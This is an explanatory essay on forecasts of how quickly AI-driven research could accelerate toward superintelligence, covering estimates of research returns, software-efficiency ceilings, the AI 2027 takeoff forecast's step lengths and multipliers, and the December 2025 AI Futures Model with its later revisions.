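The usual way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli takes AI efficiency to have grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. Both numbers are uncertain. The efficiency figure combines four studies that disagree by more than a factor of ten, and the two growth rates come from different periods. The companies' computing power also grew over those years. If the extra chips contributed to the better algorithms, researchers with a fixed stock of chips would achieve less than these estimates suggest.

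The lowest of the four efficiency estimates comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old types of model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but most of it came from changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run. Only a 2.6-fold gain, or less than 10% a year, was independent of scale. If new algorithms help mainly in ever larger training runs, a software explosion on a fixed number of chips would run out of useful discoveries early.

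Cunningham and colleagues suggest a less discouraging explanation. Companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were building larger and larger systems, so they had no reason to look for anything else. Human or AI researchers who could not get more chips would look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs. We can't tell from the historical record how many such algorithms exist, because few people have searched for them.

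### Efficiency or capability

Estimates of r usually count only efficiency gains. Researchers have not agreed on how to count new capabilities, and the choice of method can raise or lower the estimate.

If Kokotajlo and Lifland are right that efficiency figures leave out much of what software research achieves, the true r is higher than the usual estimates. That would make the r of 4 implied by *AI 2027* easier to defend.

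Tadepalli also thinks the standard model leaves out the difference between efficiency and capability, but he draws a more cautious conclusion. In that model, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he divides AI research into tasks AI can do and tasks only humans can do. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

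Neither kind of progress can sustain an explosion alone. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit research output. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how far one task can substitute for another, unlimited AI labour on half the tasks would raise output only about sixfold. If only capability improves, a fixed AI workforce has to cover more and more tasks. Each kind of progress therefore has its own version of r, and both have to be above 1 to sustain an explosion. The lower one eventually determines how fast progress accelerates.

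His estimate for efficiency is the 1.07 in the table. For capability he used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He inferred from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do until then. He credited a little under half of the trend to software and arrived at a capability return of 3.45.

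When he varied the inputs at random, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of cases. He does not treat the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The importance of efficiency is a firmer result. No explosion occurred in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

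The two positions differ on whether greater intelligence can make up for small numbers. In Tadepalli's model it cannot, partly because the model treats an AI that picks far better experiments than any human as merely a more efficient worker. It therefore can't represent the kind of explosion that the AI Futures Project considers most important, in which AI's research taste rises far above the human level. The capability estimate also assumes that AI will take over long, open-ended research projects at the rate implied by METR's much shorter tasks. The model does show that progress can accelerate without AI automating every research task, as long as the share left to humans keeps shrinking quickly.

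### Ceilings on software

However large r is, efficiency cannot improve forever. GATE includes this by multiplying the growth rate of software by the share of the distance to a ceiling that is still left:

share left = (log ceiling − log current level) ÷ (log ceiling − log starting level)

GATE's default ceiling on software efficiency is 10⁴ times the early 2025 level, according to its parameter table, though the accompanying text gives 10⁵. With a ceiling of 10⁴, a hundredfold gain is halfway there on a log scale, and from that point software improves at half the speed it otherwise would.

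Adding this brake to the earlier example with r = 2 barely changes the first few doublings but makes the last ones much longer. The doublings keep getting shorter until the eleventh, which takes 27 days. The thirteenth takes nearly eight weeks, compared with three days without a ceiling, and the fourteenth never finishes. With a ceiling of 10¹², the thirteenth would take four days, and the doublings would keep getting shorter for many more steps.

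A ceiling matters even more when r is only slightly above 1. With r = 1.2 and a ceiling of 10⁴, progress stops accelerating after a gain of about 25-fold, and further gains come more and more slowly, whereas without a ceiling every doubling would be shorter than the last. How early the slowdown starts depends on the formula for how the ceiling slows progress, which was chosen for convenience in GATE. If software instead improved freely until it hit a hard limit, the doublings before the limit would take as long as they would without a ceiling, and there would be none after it.

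The evidence for any particular ceiling is weak. GATE relies on three rough arguments for its ceiling. One is simply that algorithms had become about four orders of magnitude more efficient since 2014 and might well improve by another four. Another, based on a theoretical minimum size for a model that can classify images, suggests that one leading image classifier could have been trained with ten orders of magnitude less computation.

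The third argument is Davidson's comparison with the brain. A human brain performs an estimated 10²⁴ operations in the first 30 years of life, whereas Davidson's median estimate for training human-level AI was 10³⁶. If software could learn as efficiently as a brain, its efficiency would rise by a factor of 10¹². Both numbers are very uncertain, and the brain may not be the best possible learner. GATE lets users set the ceiling anywhere from 50 to 10⁸, and even the maximum is well below Davidson's figure.

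Davidson and Houlden allowed for efficiency improvements beyond the brain, which they estimated by asking various people how efficiency might improve further and by how much. One of the two later agreed with a critic that the true uncertainty was far wider than their simulations assumed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more probable. A low ceiling would make them less probable. Davidson's conversion equates ten years of progress with at least ten orders of magnitude, so a ceiling of 10⁴ would rule out the outcome that he and Houlden gave a 20% chance.

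## How did the AI 2027 forecast put a length on each step?

An estimate of r helps show whether progress will speed up, but not how many months separate one named level from the next. Kokotajlo and Lifland tried to estimate those months in *Takeoff Forecast*, published in April 2025 alongside the *AI 2027* story. For each step, they estimated how long human researchers would need without AI help, then divided that time by the progress multiplier, since AI would by then be doing much of the research.

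| Step | Human-only time, median and 80% interval | Progress multiplier, start to end | Calendar time, median and 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 15% chance of zero; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years (0 to 0.95) |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years (0.04 to 56, probably a misprint for 5.6) |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years (0.01 to more than 100) |

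Human-only time grows about fivefold from each step to the next. Calendar time doesn't grow with it, because the multiplier rises faster. If the multiplier had stopped at 25, the step from SAR to SIAR would take nine months and the step from SIAR to ASI nearly four years. The whole takeoff would last about five years instead of one.

### Dividing by a moving multiplier

The multiplier changes during a step, so a single division isn't enough. When the first SAR arrives, AI makes research 25 times as fast, and 19 years of human work would take nine months at that speed. By the time a SIAR arrives, the multiplier is 250, and the same work would take four weeks. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the multiplier rises exponentially between the two values. If it grows by the same percentage with each equal share of the work, the time for the whole step is:

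calendar time = H × (1 − A/B) ÷ (A × ln(B/A))

H is the human-only time, A the multiplier at the start, B the multiplier at the end and ln the natural logarithm. With their median values, the formula gives:

SAR to SIAR: 19 × 0.9 ÷ (25 × 2.303) = 0.30 years

SIAR to ASI: 95 × 0.875 ÷ (250 × 2.079) = 0.16 years

Both match the medians from their simulation. For the step from SC to SAR, a human-only time of four years gives 0.40 years. The 15% chance that this step takes no time lowers the overall median human-only time to about 3.4 years. That gives 0.34 years, which rounds to the published 0.3.

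The starting multiplier affects a step's length more than the final one does, because most of the time passes while progress is still slow. In the step from SAR to SIAR, the first half of the work takes about three-quarters of the time. Doubling the final multiplier to 500 would shorten the step by about a fifth, while doubling the starting multiplier to 50 would shorten it by more than a third.

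Kokotajlo and Lifland give 56 years as the upper end of the 80% interval for the step from SAR to SIAR, but they probably meant 5.6. They also give only a 10% chance that a SIAR arrives after 2034, which is inconsistent with an upper end of 56 years. Under the formula, their upper end for human-only time, 380 years, comes to about six calendar years.

### Why the whole takes longer than the sum of the medians

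A simple example shows why the median takeoff lasts thirteen months when the medians of the three steps add up to only nine. Suppose a step is equally likely to take one, three or ten months, so that its median is three. Two such independent steps have nine equally likely combinations, and five include at least one ten-month step. The median total is therefore eleven months, although the two medians add up to six.

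If long delays always came together, the medians of the two steps would add up exactly to the median of the total, because both steps would take one month, or both three, or both ten. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation assumes a weaker link, in which a long human-only time from SC to SAR usually, but not always, goes with a long one from SAR to SIAR.

This makes it easy to misread a list of median dates. The forecast's medians are July 2027 for the SAR, November 2027 for the SIAR and April 2028 for ASI. The last two dates are five months apart, but the median length of the step between them is two months. Lifland told AXRP that in his later forecast, his median dates for the AC and TED-AI were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years.

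The *AI 2027* story reaches ASI in December 2027, nine months after the SC. Each step takes roughly its typical time. Because no step is unusually slow, the story's takeoff is faster than the forecast's median.

### How long would humans need?

Human-only time comes from a thought experiment. A company has just built an SC, but its researchers may not use it to speed up their work. The company can't hire more researchers or buy more chips, and it can't train a new system with more computation than the SC took. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked how long these researchers would need to build an SAR, and divided the answer into cases:

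| What the SC lacks | Probability | Human-only time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | 0 years |
| Skills it could learn from new training tasks, with no more compute than before | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) |
| Skills it could learn from new training tasks, but only with much more compute or better algorithms | 30% | about 5 years (2 to 15) |
| Something that requires a scientific advance | 30% | about 5 years (2 to 15) |

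The new training tasks might include managing a team of SCs, replicating a paper or predicting the result of an experiment before it runs. Such work is hard to score automatically. One scientific advance might be a way of learning from much less data. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected such a problem to take years but not decades because, by their account, game-playing AI went from AlphaGo to the far more data-efficient EfficientZero in about a decade. This is weak evidence about research because it is a single example, and success is easier to measure in games, which have a clear winner or score.

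For the cases above zero, AI 2027 gives a median of four years and an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years. Elsewhere it gives the upper end as 20 years. The higher figure would barely affect the median, but it would make a slow first step more likely.

For the step from SAR to SIAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland started from the definition of a SIAR as an AI that exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the median researcher and the best. They assumed that each doubling of total research effort raises AI's research ability by a fixed ratio, so getting from the best researcher to a SIAR takes twice as many doublings as getting from the median researcher to the best.

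They counted total effort in years of research at the 2025 rate. They estimated that matching the median researcher would take a total of ten years' work, and that an SAR would take five more. Going from 10 to 15 multiplies the total by 1.5. Going twice as far means multiplying it by 1.5 twice more, which takes it from 15 to 33.75:

15 × 2^(2 × log₂(15/10)) − 15 = 18.75 years

This is the source of the 19 years in the table. To get the five years, they started with their four-year estimate for the step from SC to SAR and added at most three years, because an AI would probably match the median researcher slightly before it became an SC. They described the ten years as a quick estimate.

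The result is very sensitive to the five-year estimate. If researchers needed ten years, the total would double from 10 to 20, and a SIAR would require another 60 years. If they needed one year, a SIAR would require another 2.3 years, and if they needed 25, nearly 400. The formula in effect cubes the total effort up to the SAR, so a moderately pessimistic guess about one step becomes an extremely pessimistic one about the next. In about 1% of cases, the step from SAR to SIAR would take more than 10,000 human-only years, or about 170 calendar years even with the multipliers.

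The estimate of 95 years for the step from SIAR to ASI extends the same reasoning. An ASI has to beat the best person in each field, not just at one company. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this would take slightly less than another jump the size of the one from SAR to SIAR. An ASI also has to excel at every kind of cognitive work, which they thought would add about half a jump because they expected many research skills to transfer. They settled on 1.5 jumps, with an 80% interval from 0.3 to 7.5. With the central values, the formula gives about 80 years, and their simulation gave a median of 95. The interval for the number of jumps is so wide that the upper end for human-only time reached a million years, which they considered probably too high.

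These figures also imply that r falls during the takeoff. Between the median researcher and the SAR, a 50% increase in total research speeds up progress about fivefold, which gives the r of about 4 in the comparison above. From SAR to SIAR, total research slightly more than doubles and progress speeds up tenfold, so r is about 2.8. From SIAR to ASI, total research almost quadruples and progress speeds up eightfold, so r is about 1.6. The AI Futures Project later published nearly identical values for the last two steps, 2.77 and 1.56. The forecast is therefore much less aggressive about the last step than an r of 4 suggests, and its r for that step is within the range of several other estimates.

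Lifland told AXRP that the human-only times were probably the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know even how to ask about them. No company has ever had a superhuman coder (SC) and chosen not to use it, and AI companies have no recent experience of doing years of research on the same chips.

### Where did the multipliers come from?

Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that superhuman coders would make coding about 100 times as fast, taking into account their speed, numbers and skill. Research as a whole would speed up far less, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for them to run. Faster coding would mainly help a company get more out of its chips.

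For example, suppose a company gives its best team 20% of its chips. If it gave that team all of them, the team might work only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would have little to do while the team wrote its next experiment. With SCs, the next experiment would be ready almost immediately, so the team could work about five times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated several such effects and multiplied them together, then did the same for the extra speed-up from an SAR:

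| Effect | With an SC | Further effect with an SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Moving chips to the most urgent project | 1.5 to 3 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Avoiding bugs and stopping experiments early | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Designing more informative experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Identical copies sharing blind spots | 0.8 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 |
| Better research taste through numbers | not counted | 2 to 8 |
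| Better research taste through skill | not counted | 1.5 to 5 |

The SC column totalled 5.8, which the forecasters lowered to 5. The SAR column, multiplied by the SC's 5, gave 417. This seemed too high to them, so they used two other methods instead.

Multiplying many guesses compounds small errors in the same direction. If each of the seven SAR factors were 30% too high, correcting them would reduce 417 to about 66. The same correction to the five SC factors would reduce 5.8 to 1.6, yet Kokotajlo and Lifland kept the SC estimate. They acknowledged that the implausible SAR result was a reason to lower the SC estimate too. But they had also left out any help that an SC would give in choosing experiments, which would have raised it.

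Their first alternative for the SAR began with a company where every human researcher works 30 times as fast. In each day of their own experience, these researchers would have only a thirtieth of the usual compute. To find out how much this would slow them down, Kokotajlo and Lifland used an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, who estimated how fast they would work with 10% of their present compute. The median answer was 60% of their current speed. They lowered this to 40%, since research at the leading companies relies more on compute, and estimated that researchers with a thirtieth of the compute would work at 22% of their normal speed:

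30 × 22% ≈ 7

The formula in their footnote gives 26%, which would make the result nearly 8. Their adjustment to the poll matters more, since the original 60% would make the result about 14. The individual answers ranged from 20% to 100%, which would give results from about 3 to 30.

The forecasters then removed the simplifications one by one. Having 30 copies of each researcher would triple the speed of progress, and making every copy as good as the company's best researcher would multiply it by another 2.5. A lack of diversity among the copies would roughly halve the total. The resulting estimate was a 26-fold speedup, with a 90% interval from 8 to 139.

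The factor of 2.5 came from a survey of eight friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked how much faster a company's research would go if everyone there were as good as its best person rather than its median person. The median answer was 6.25 times overall and 3.25 times for research taste alone. Before seeing the answers, Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 for the overall figure. Since a real company already has some of its best people, they took the square root of 6.25, which is 2.5. The sample was very small and unrepresentative, but the respondents had seen the differences between colleagues at first hand.

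The other alternative used interviews from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). Five current or former researchers at leading AI companies imagined that their company had 30 digital copies of each employee, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person. One thought that three years of progress would take two years, and another thought that 60 years of progress would take three. Kokotajlo and Lifland summarised the answers as a typical speed-up of about five times.

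They doubled this figure because the interviews were about overall progress. About half of that progress comes from growing training compute, and AI researchers would speed up only the other half. They then multiplied by 2.5 again to account for every copy being as good as the best researcher, which gave 24, with a 90% interval from 5 to 112.

Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised by how closely 26 and 24 agreed, and chose 25. The agreement is less reassuring because both numbers include the 2.5 from the same survey, so an error in that figure would skew both in the same direction. The interviews also have weaknesses. Forethought recruited the five researchers through its own contacts and considered them most representative of people who expect fairly quick progress. Most of them named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One expected a tenfold speed-up for the next three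 years' worth of progress but only about threefold for ten years' worth, a decline that a single multiplier can't capture.

The interviews also support the decision to set 417 aside. The researchers estimated the overall speed-up as well as the separate effects of changes such as never having bugs or choosing better experiments. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, multiplying the separate estimates typically gave a speed-up of about 14 times, almost three times the researchers' direct estimate. The interviews can't show whether people overestimate the separate effects or underestimate the overall speed-up.

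For the SIAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland used only the survey's figure for research taste, 3.25, because they expected engineering to matter less once an SAR was doing it. Squaring that figure gives about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. If the best researcher's taste were worth only twice the median's, the multiplier would reach 100, and the step from SIAR to ASI would take about five months instead of two, assuming the same human-only times. For ASI, the same method would have given a further increase of about 18-fold, but they reduced it to 8-fold because they expected diminishing returns.

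Some critics argue that the multiplier can't rise this far. If researchers spend 10% of their time on a task that AI can't speed up, research can never go more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI can also choose better experiments. If each experiment yields twice as much progress, research goes twice as fast, even if every experiment takes as long as before. This answers the objection in principle, but the multipliers of 250 and 2,000 then depend on AI developing much better research taste than any human has, and the survey only compared humans with each other.

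### What did other forecasters expect?

Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked four forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, for their own estimates. Their combined median for the step from SC to SAR was 0.55 years, with an upper end of 2.1 years. That moved the median date of the SAR from July to October 2027.

Three of the FutureSearch forecasters also estimated the step from SAR to SIAR, assuming the SAR arrived in 2027. Their median was one year, with an interval from 0.1 to 2.1 years, so they expected the step to take about three times as long as Kokotajlo and Lifland did. Yet they thought humans alone would need 11.5 years, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19. Dividing 11.5 years of work by one calendar year gives an average multiplier of roughly 12, compared with 64 for Kokotajlo and Lifland. The two groups disagreed more about how much AI would speed up research than about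 how much research remained. The FutureSearch forecasters also gave less weight to extremely long delays, with an upper end of 27 years for human-only time, compared with 380 for Kokotajlo and Lifland.

In *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025), FutureSearch explained why it expected slower progress. Experiments can take weeks or months, and researchers need to know a great deal about their organisation and the outside world. Both points support a lower multiplier. FutureSearch also thought that companies might prioritise selling products over building AI for their own research, and that governments might intervene. Such decisions could delay a takeoff even if every technical estimate in *Takeoff Forecast* were right.

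### Missing uncertainty and fixed compute

The 80% intervals in *Takeoff Forecast* reflect uncertainty about human-only time but not about the multipliers. Jurkovic and Lifland explain in *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations*, the notes that accompany the code, that they ran out of time to include uncertainty about the multipliers. Including it would have a large effect. With the median human-only times, the three steps would take about two years in total if the SAR's multiplier were 8 and under four months if it were 139, assuming the later multipliers changed in proportion. Those two values are the ends of the interval from the poll-based method.

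Jurkovic and Lifland also left out growth in training compute, an omission that affects the slow cases most. If software research stalls before ASI, the simulated company can only wait for more software progress, sometimes for centuries, whereas a real company would buy more chips. This simplification accounts for part of the forecast's probability that ASI arrives only after 2100. When the AI Futures Project later compared the 2025 forecast with a model in which compute grows, it found that the forecast gave higher probabilities to both very fast and very slow takeoffs.

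Kokotajlo and Lifland said they relied on intuition because there wasn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. Each chose some of the inputs, and they describe the result as closer to Kokotajlo's view than to Lifland's. They disagreed about the 7 in the estimate for the SAR. Lifland wanted to raise it to about 10 because AIs don't need to sleep, while Kokotajlo preferred to keep it at 7.

The match between the forecast and the *AI 2027* story doesn't independently support either one. Lifland told AXRP that the forecast influenced the spacing of the levels in the story but mainly served to explain the team's reasoning.

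## How does the AI Futures Model time the steps, and why did it slow them down?

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the forecasts behind *AI 2027* with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model. In the April 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland had estimated a human-only time and a progress multiplier for each level. The new model simulates a leading company's chips, coding and choice of experiments from the 2010s onwards, and the simulated AI reaches a level when it meets that level's definition. The simulation therefore determines how long each step takes.

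Some parameter values come from data, and the AI Futures Project describes the rest as intuitive guesses. To show the uncertainty, it runs the model many times with values drawn at random from a forecaster's ranges. The December results below use Lifland's ranges.

### Automating coding

The model forecasts progress up to the AC by extrapolating METR's time horizon, the length of coding task that an AI can complete. The forecasters guess what time horizon an AC would need, then use the trend to estimate how much effective compute it would take to reach it. They adjust the trend because AI increasingly helps with the research and growth in chips and staff may slow. They also allow the time horizon to grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that beat humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches.

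METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing the parameter behind that last adjustment can move the AC from 2028 to 2049. The parameter determines when takeoff begins, but the time horizon doesn't directly affect how long the later steps take.

### Automating research taste

The time from AC to SAR depends on how good the first AC already is at choosing experiments, how quickly it gets better, and how much faster research goes once AI does all the coding. The model combines these in one quantity:

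research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Experiment throughput is how much experimenting a company gets done. It depends on both experiment compute and coding. Lifland told AXRP that infinitely fast coding would speed up research about 15 times, because the company would still have to wait for chips. With the model's central settings, and weights that match his figure of 15, the formula is roughly:

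throughput = [0.66 × C^(−0.1) + 0.34 × L^(−0.155)]^(−6.45)

C is experiment compute and L is the speed of coding, both relative to a starting value of 1. Making coding ten times as fast only doubles throughput, and making it a hundred times as fast multiplies throughput by about 3.4. Adding coders helps even less, since in the model a hundred times as many coders are equivalent to the original staff working ten times as fast. The ceiling of 15 is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 2 to about 200.

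Research taste has no such ceiling in the formula. If each of a company's experiments is worth five times as much, the company gets five times the research effort from the same chips. This is why the AI Futures Project expects any very fast takeoff to come mainly from taste.

Better AI research taste doesn't help much at first. In the model, AI replaces the human researchers whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's overall taste is the average across the remaining humans and the AI. While AI is replacing only the weakest researchers, that average barely moves. Once AI passes the best of them, every improvement in its taste raises the company's average. Under Kokotajlo's settings in December 2025, AI would have the taste of a median researcher at about the time it made coding ten times as fast.

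### Self-improvement without human researchers

After the SAR, AI does all the research, and progress in the model becomes a feedback loop. Accumulated research effort makes software more efficient, which raises effective compute and improves AI's taste. Better taste then increases research effort. METR says its own simpler model can be used to estimate when an AC or SAR will arrive, but not the takeoff that follows, because it doesn't include taste as a separate skill.

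The company divides its chips in fixed shares between training, experiments and running its AI coders, so buying more chips gives it more capable AI as well as more experiments. In some simulated takeoffs, AI goes from SAR to ASI within months, but in others software progress fizzles out and the company can't reach ASI until it has more chips.

The model follows research ability in detail but translates it into general ability only very roughly. For example, to estimate when TED-AI arrives, the forecasters estimate how far research taste has to rise above the SAR's level before AI would also match experts in other fields. The dates for TED-AI and ASI therefore depend on an extra guess that isn't needed for the SAR and SIAR dates.

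### The taste-only singularity

The fastest takeoffs usually involve what the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity, in which improvements in research taste are enough to make each doubling of the progress multiplier take less time than the last, even without more chips or better coding. The doublings would eventually stop at some limit of intelligence, but the project ignores that limit in this part of its analysis because it usually slows the path to ASI only slightly.

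Lifland explained on the AXRP podcast that whether such a singularity occurs depends on two numbers. The first, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. To make its software ten times as efficient, a company has to multiply its total research effort so far by 10^β. The second, m, measures how quickly taste improves. Each time software becomes ten times as efficient, taste becomes 10^m times as good. Progress accelerates if m is greater than β.

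In the median case, a tenfold gain in software efficiency makes taste about 1.8 times as good (m = 0.248), so the company does 1.8 times as much research on the same chips. But the next tenfold gain requires about 2.1 times as much research as the last one (β = 0.315), so it takes about 17% longer.

The AI Futures Project measures the change with b, the length of one doubling of the progress multiplier divided by the length of the doubling before it:

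b = 2^(β/m − 1) = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

Each doubling of the multiplier therefore takes about 20% longer than the previous one. The figure is higher than 17% because doubling taste takes a 16-fold gain in software. An r of about 0.8 would have the same effect. In the April 2025 forecast, b was 0.64 between the SAR and SIAR and 0.78 between the SIAR and ASI. The project summarises these values as 0.7.

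That forecast had the multiplier rise from 25 to 2,000 between the SAR and ASI, which is slightly more than six doublings. If the first doubling takes six months, b makes a large difference to the total:

| Case | b | Sixth doubling | Six doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest the model allows | 0.5 | 6 days | 12 months |
| April 2025 forecast | 0.7 | 1 month | 18 months |
| No acceleration | 1 | 6 months | 36 months |
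| AI Futures Model, median case | 1.2 | 15 months | 60 months |

In 38% of the simulations b is below 1, so better taste alone is enough for acceleration. In 17% it is below 0.7, which is at least as aggressive as the April 2025 forecast.

### Why did the estimate of b rise?

The acceleration in the April 2025 forecast came from Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess about the step from SC to SAR. They had no direct evidence on how quickly AI's taste would improve.

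The new model calculates b from the gap in research taste between the best and the median researcher, the speed at which AI's taste improves, and the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The AI Futures Project had already estimated the taste gap for the April forecast, and it considers its new estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find fairly aggressive. Most of the slowdown must therefore come from the speed at which AI's taste improves, which the project now estimates from how quickly AI has crossed the human range in other fields. This is better than working backwards from a guess, but research taste may improve faster or slower than those other skills.

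Lifland told AXRP that almost nobody had studied this speed publicly, although he considers it the most important parameter for a fast takeoff. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published new estimates from its forecasters, two of whom had considered the forthcoming results from P-Zero Research. The table shows how b would change with their estimates if everything else stayed at Lifland's December 2025 values. A higher taste slope means AI moves up the range of human researchers faster.

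| Forecaster | Taste slope | Best researcher's taste ÷ median's | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 1.07 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 0.89 |

Lifland's seemingly small revision removes about two-thirds of the slowdown from one doubling to the next. Halstead and Kokotajlo's central estimates put b below 1 and so imply a taste-only singularity, but Lifland's doesn't. The three forecasters agree about how the loop works and don't differ greatly on the inputs, but they reach different conclusions because their estimates fall on either side of that threshold.

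### How more chips prevent a stall

A takeoff can reach ASI without a taste-only singularity, because a real company would keep adding chips. At the median rate of improvement, going from an SAR to a SIAR requires roughly a 40,000-fold increase in effective compute. If software research stopped completely, the step would take almost ten years with training compute tripling every year, and would never finish on a fixed stock of chips.

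In practice, software and chips would both contribute, and better coding would help slightly. But Lifland expects computing power and the number of human researchers to grow much more slowly in the 2030s. If AI reached the SAR level then, a company whose software progress had stalled could have to wait much longer for the extra chips.

With Lifland's parameters, the model's median time from AC to ASI is about five years. His overall view is faster:

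| Time from AC to ASI | Model | Lifland's overall view |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
| More than 3 years | 57% | 40% |

Lifland raised the chance that takeoff lasts less than three years from 43% to 60%, a much bigger change than he made to the chance that it lasts less than one year. His main reason is that the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These respond more slowly than software, so they would have little effect on a takeoff that lasted a few months, but they could matter a great deal if software progress stalled and the company needed more computing power.

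He also thinks that a company with vast amounts of AI labour would choose research that needs fewer chips. The model assumes that labour and experiment compute stay as important as they are in today's research. This would be too pessimistic if many useful ideas need a lot of thought but few experiments.

He adjusts in the opposite direction for unknown mistakes in the model. They were one of his main reasons for expecting the AC to arrive later than the model predicts. He also expects them to slow takeoff on average, but he gives more weight to the omissions that would speed it up. He told AXRP that his median time from AC to ASI was two years and his 80th percentile was ten years or slightly more.

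Kokotajlo made a similar adjustment towards faster takeoffs, although he trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on the date of the AC. In December 2025 he thought that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than better parameter estimates. One of his concerns was serial speed. The model treats experiment compute as the main limit, but some work has to happen in sequence and can't be sped up by adding chips.

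### Comparing the new takeoff with the old one

To compare the two models fairly, the AI Futures Project measured takeoff from the SC in both. The new model gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the April 2025 median of about a year, down from 50% in the April forecast. (b is also below 1 in 38% of simulations, but this is a coincidence.)

The new model also gives less weight to very slow takeoffs. The AI Futures Project thinks the range narrowed mainly because of growing compute, though it describes its investigation of this as shallow. Growing compute can explain why very slow takeoffs became less likely, but not why very fast ones did, since more chips would only speed takeoffs up. The project attributes the drop in very fast takeoffs mainly to its new way of estimating how quickly taste improves.

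The project thinks the new model still underestimates the chance of a takeoff lasting less than ten years, because it doesn't account for AI speeding up chip production. Part of the remaining slow tail therefore comes from what the model leaves out, as it did in April 2025.

A different mistake had affected the date of the SC. In the old timelines model, if AI doubled the speed of software research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast for as long as AI gave that much help. Lifland gave an extreme case on AXRP to show the problem. Even if AI made research a million times as fast as humans could, progress could be slower than it is today if software were already close to its limits, because there would be almost nothing left to find.

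Correcting this and other estimates of how much AI helps before the SC arrives made the SC's forecast date about two years later. The correction doesn't explain the slower takeoff, because the old takeoff forecast had already allowed for harder problems in its estimates of how long the work would take humans alone. Someone could therefore accept the later date and still prefer the faster takeoff.

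### Does an early arrival mean a fast takeoff?

It usually does in the model. Among simulations that reach the SC in 2027, 35% have a lower b than the April 2025 forecast, twice the share in all simulations.

The AI Futures Project gives two reasons for the correlation. First, some parameters increase the effect of automation both before and after the SC. If coding adds a lot to research, for example, a company builds the SC sooner and also makes faster progress afterward. Second, the forecasters assumed that if AI's coding improves quickly in a simulation, its research taste is likely to improve quickly too. The correlation in the results can't be evidence for this second link, because the forecasters assumed it.

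Kokotajlo isn't sure the correlation is right. He partly expects late takeoffs to be extremely fast, because companies will have far more computing power if the AC arrives late. The first methods that achieve an AC may also waste much of that power, in which case AI could make large gains by finding more efficient ones.

His argument depends on how much computing power companies have, whereas whether a stalled takeoff recovers depends on how fast they are adding more. The 2030s could have more chips than the 2020s but slower growth. If late takeoffs begin with inefficient software, the large stock of chips could matter more. If researchers have found most of the easy efficiency gains by then, a late takeoff could be slow despite the number of chips.

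### New anchors for the start of takeoff

By 2026 the forecasters wanted to rely less on METR's time horizon. They disagreed about how fast it would grow and didn't know how long a horizon an AC would need. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had lowered the horizon he required for an AC from three years to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Its median dates for the AC and TED-AI both became roughly a year and a half earlier, so the gap between them barely changed.

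In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute an AC requires. They prefer the one that uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1.

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. A simplified version of the method then gives:

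time to AC = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

This puts the AC in May 2028. If an AC corresponded to an uplift of 32, the full model's median, the date would move back by less than four months. The result is more sensitive to the doubling time. If that were 3.5 months, as Kokotajlo derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the AC would arrive in about 15 months instead of 21.

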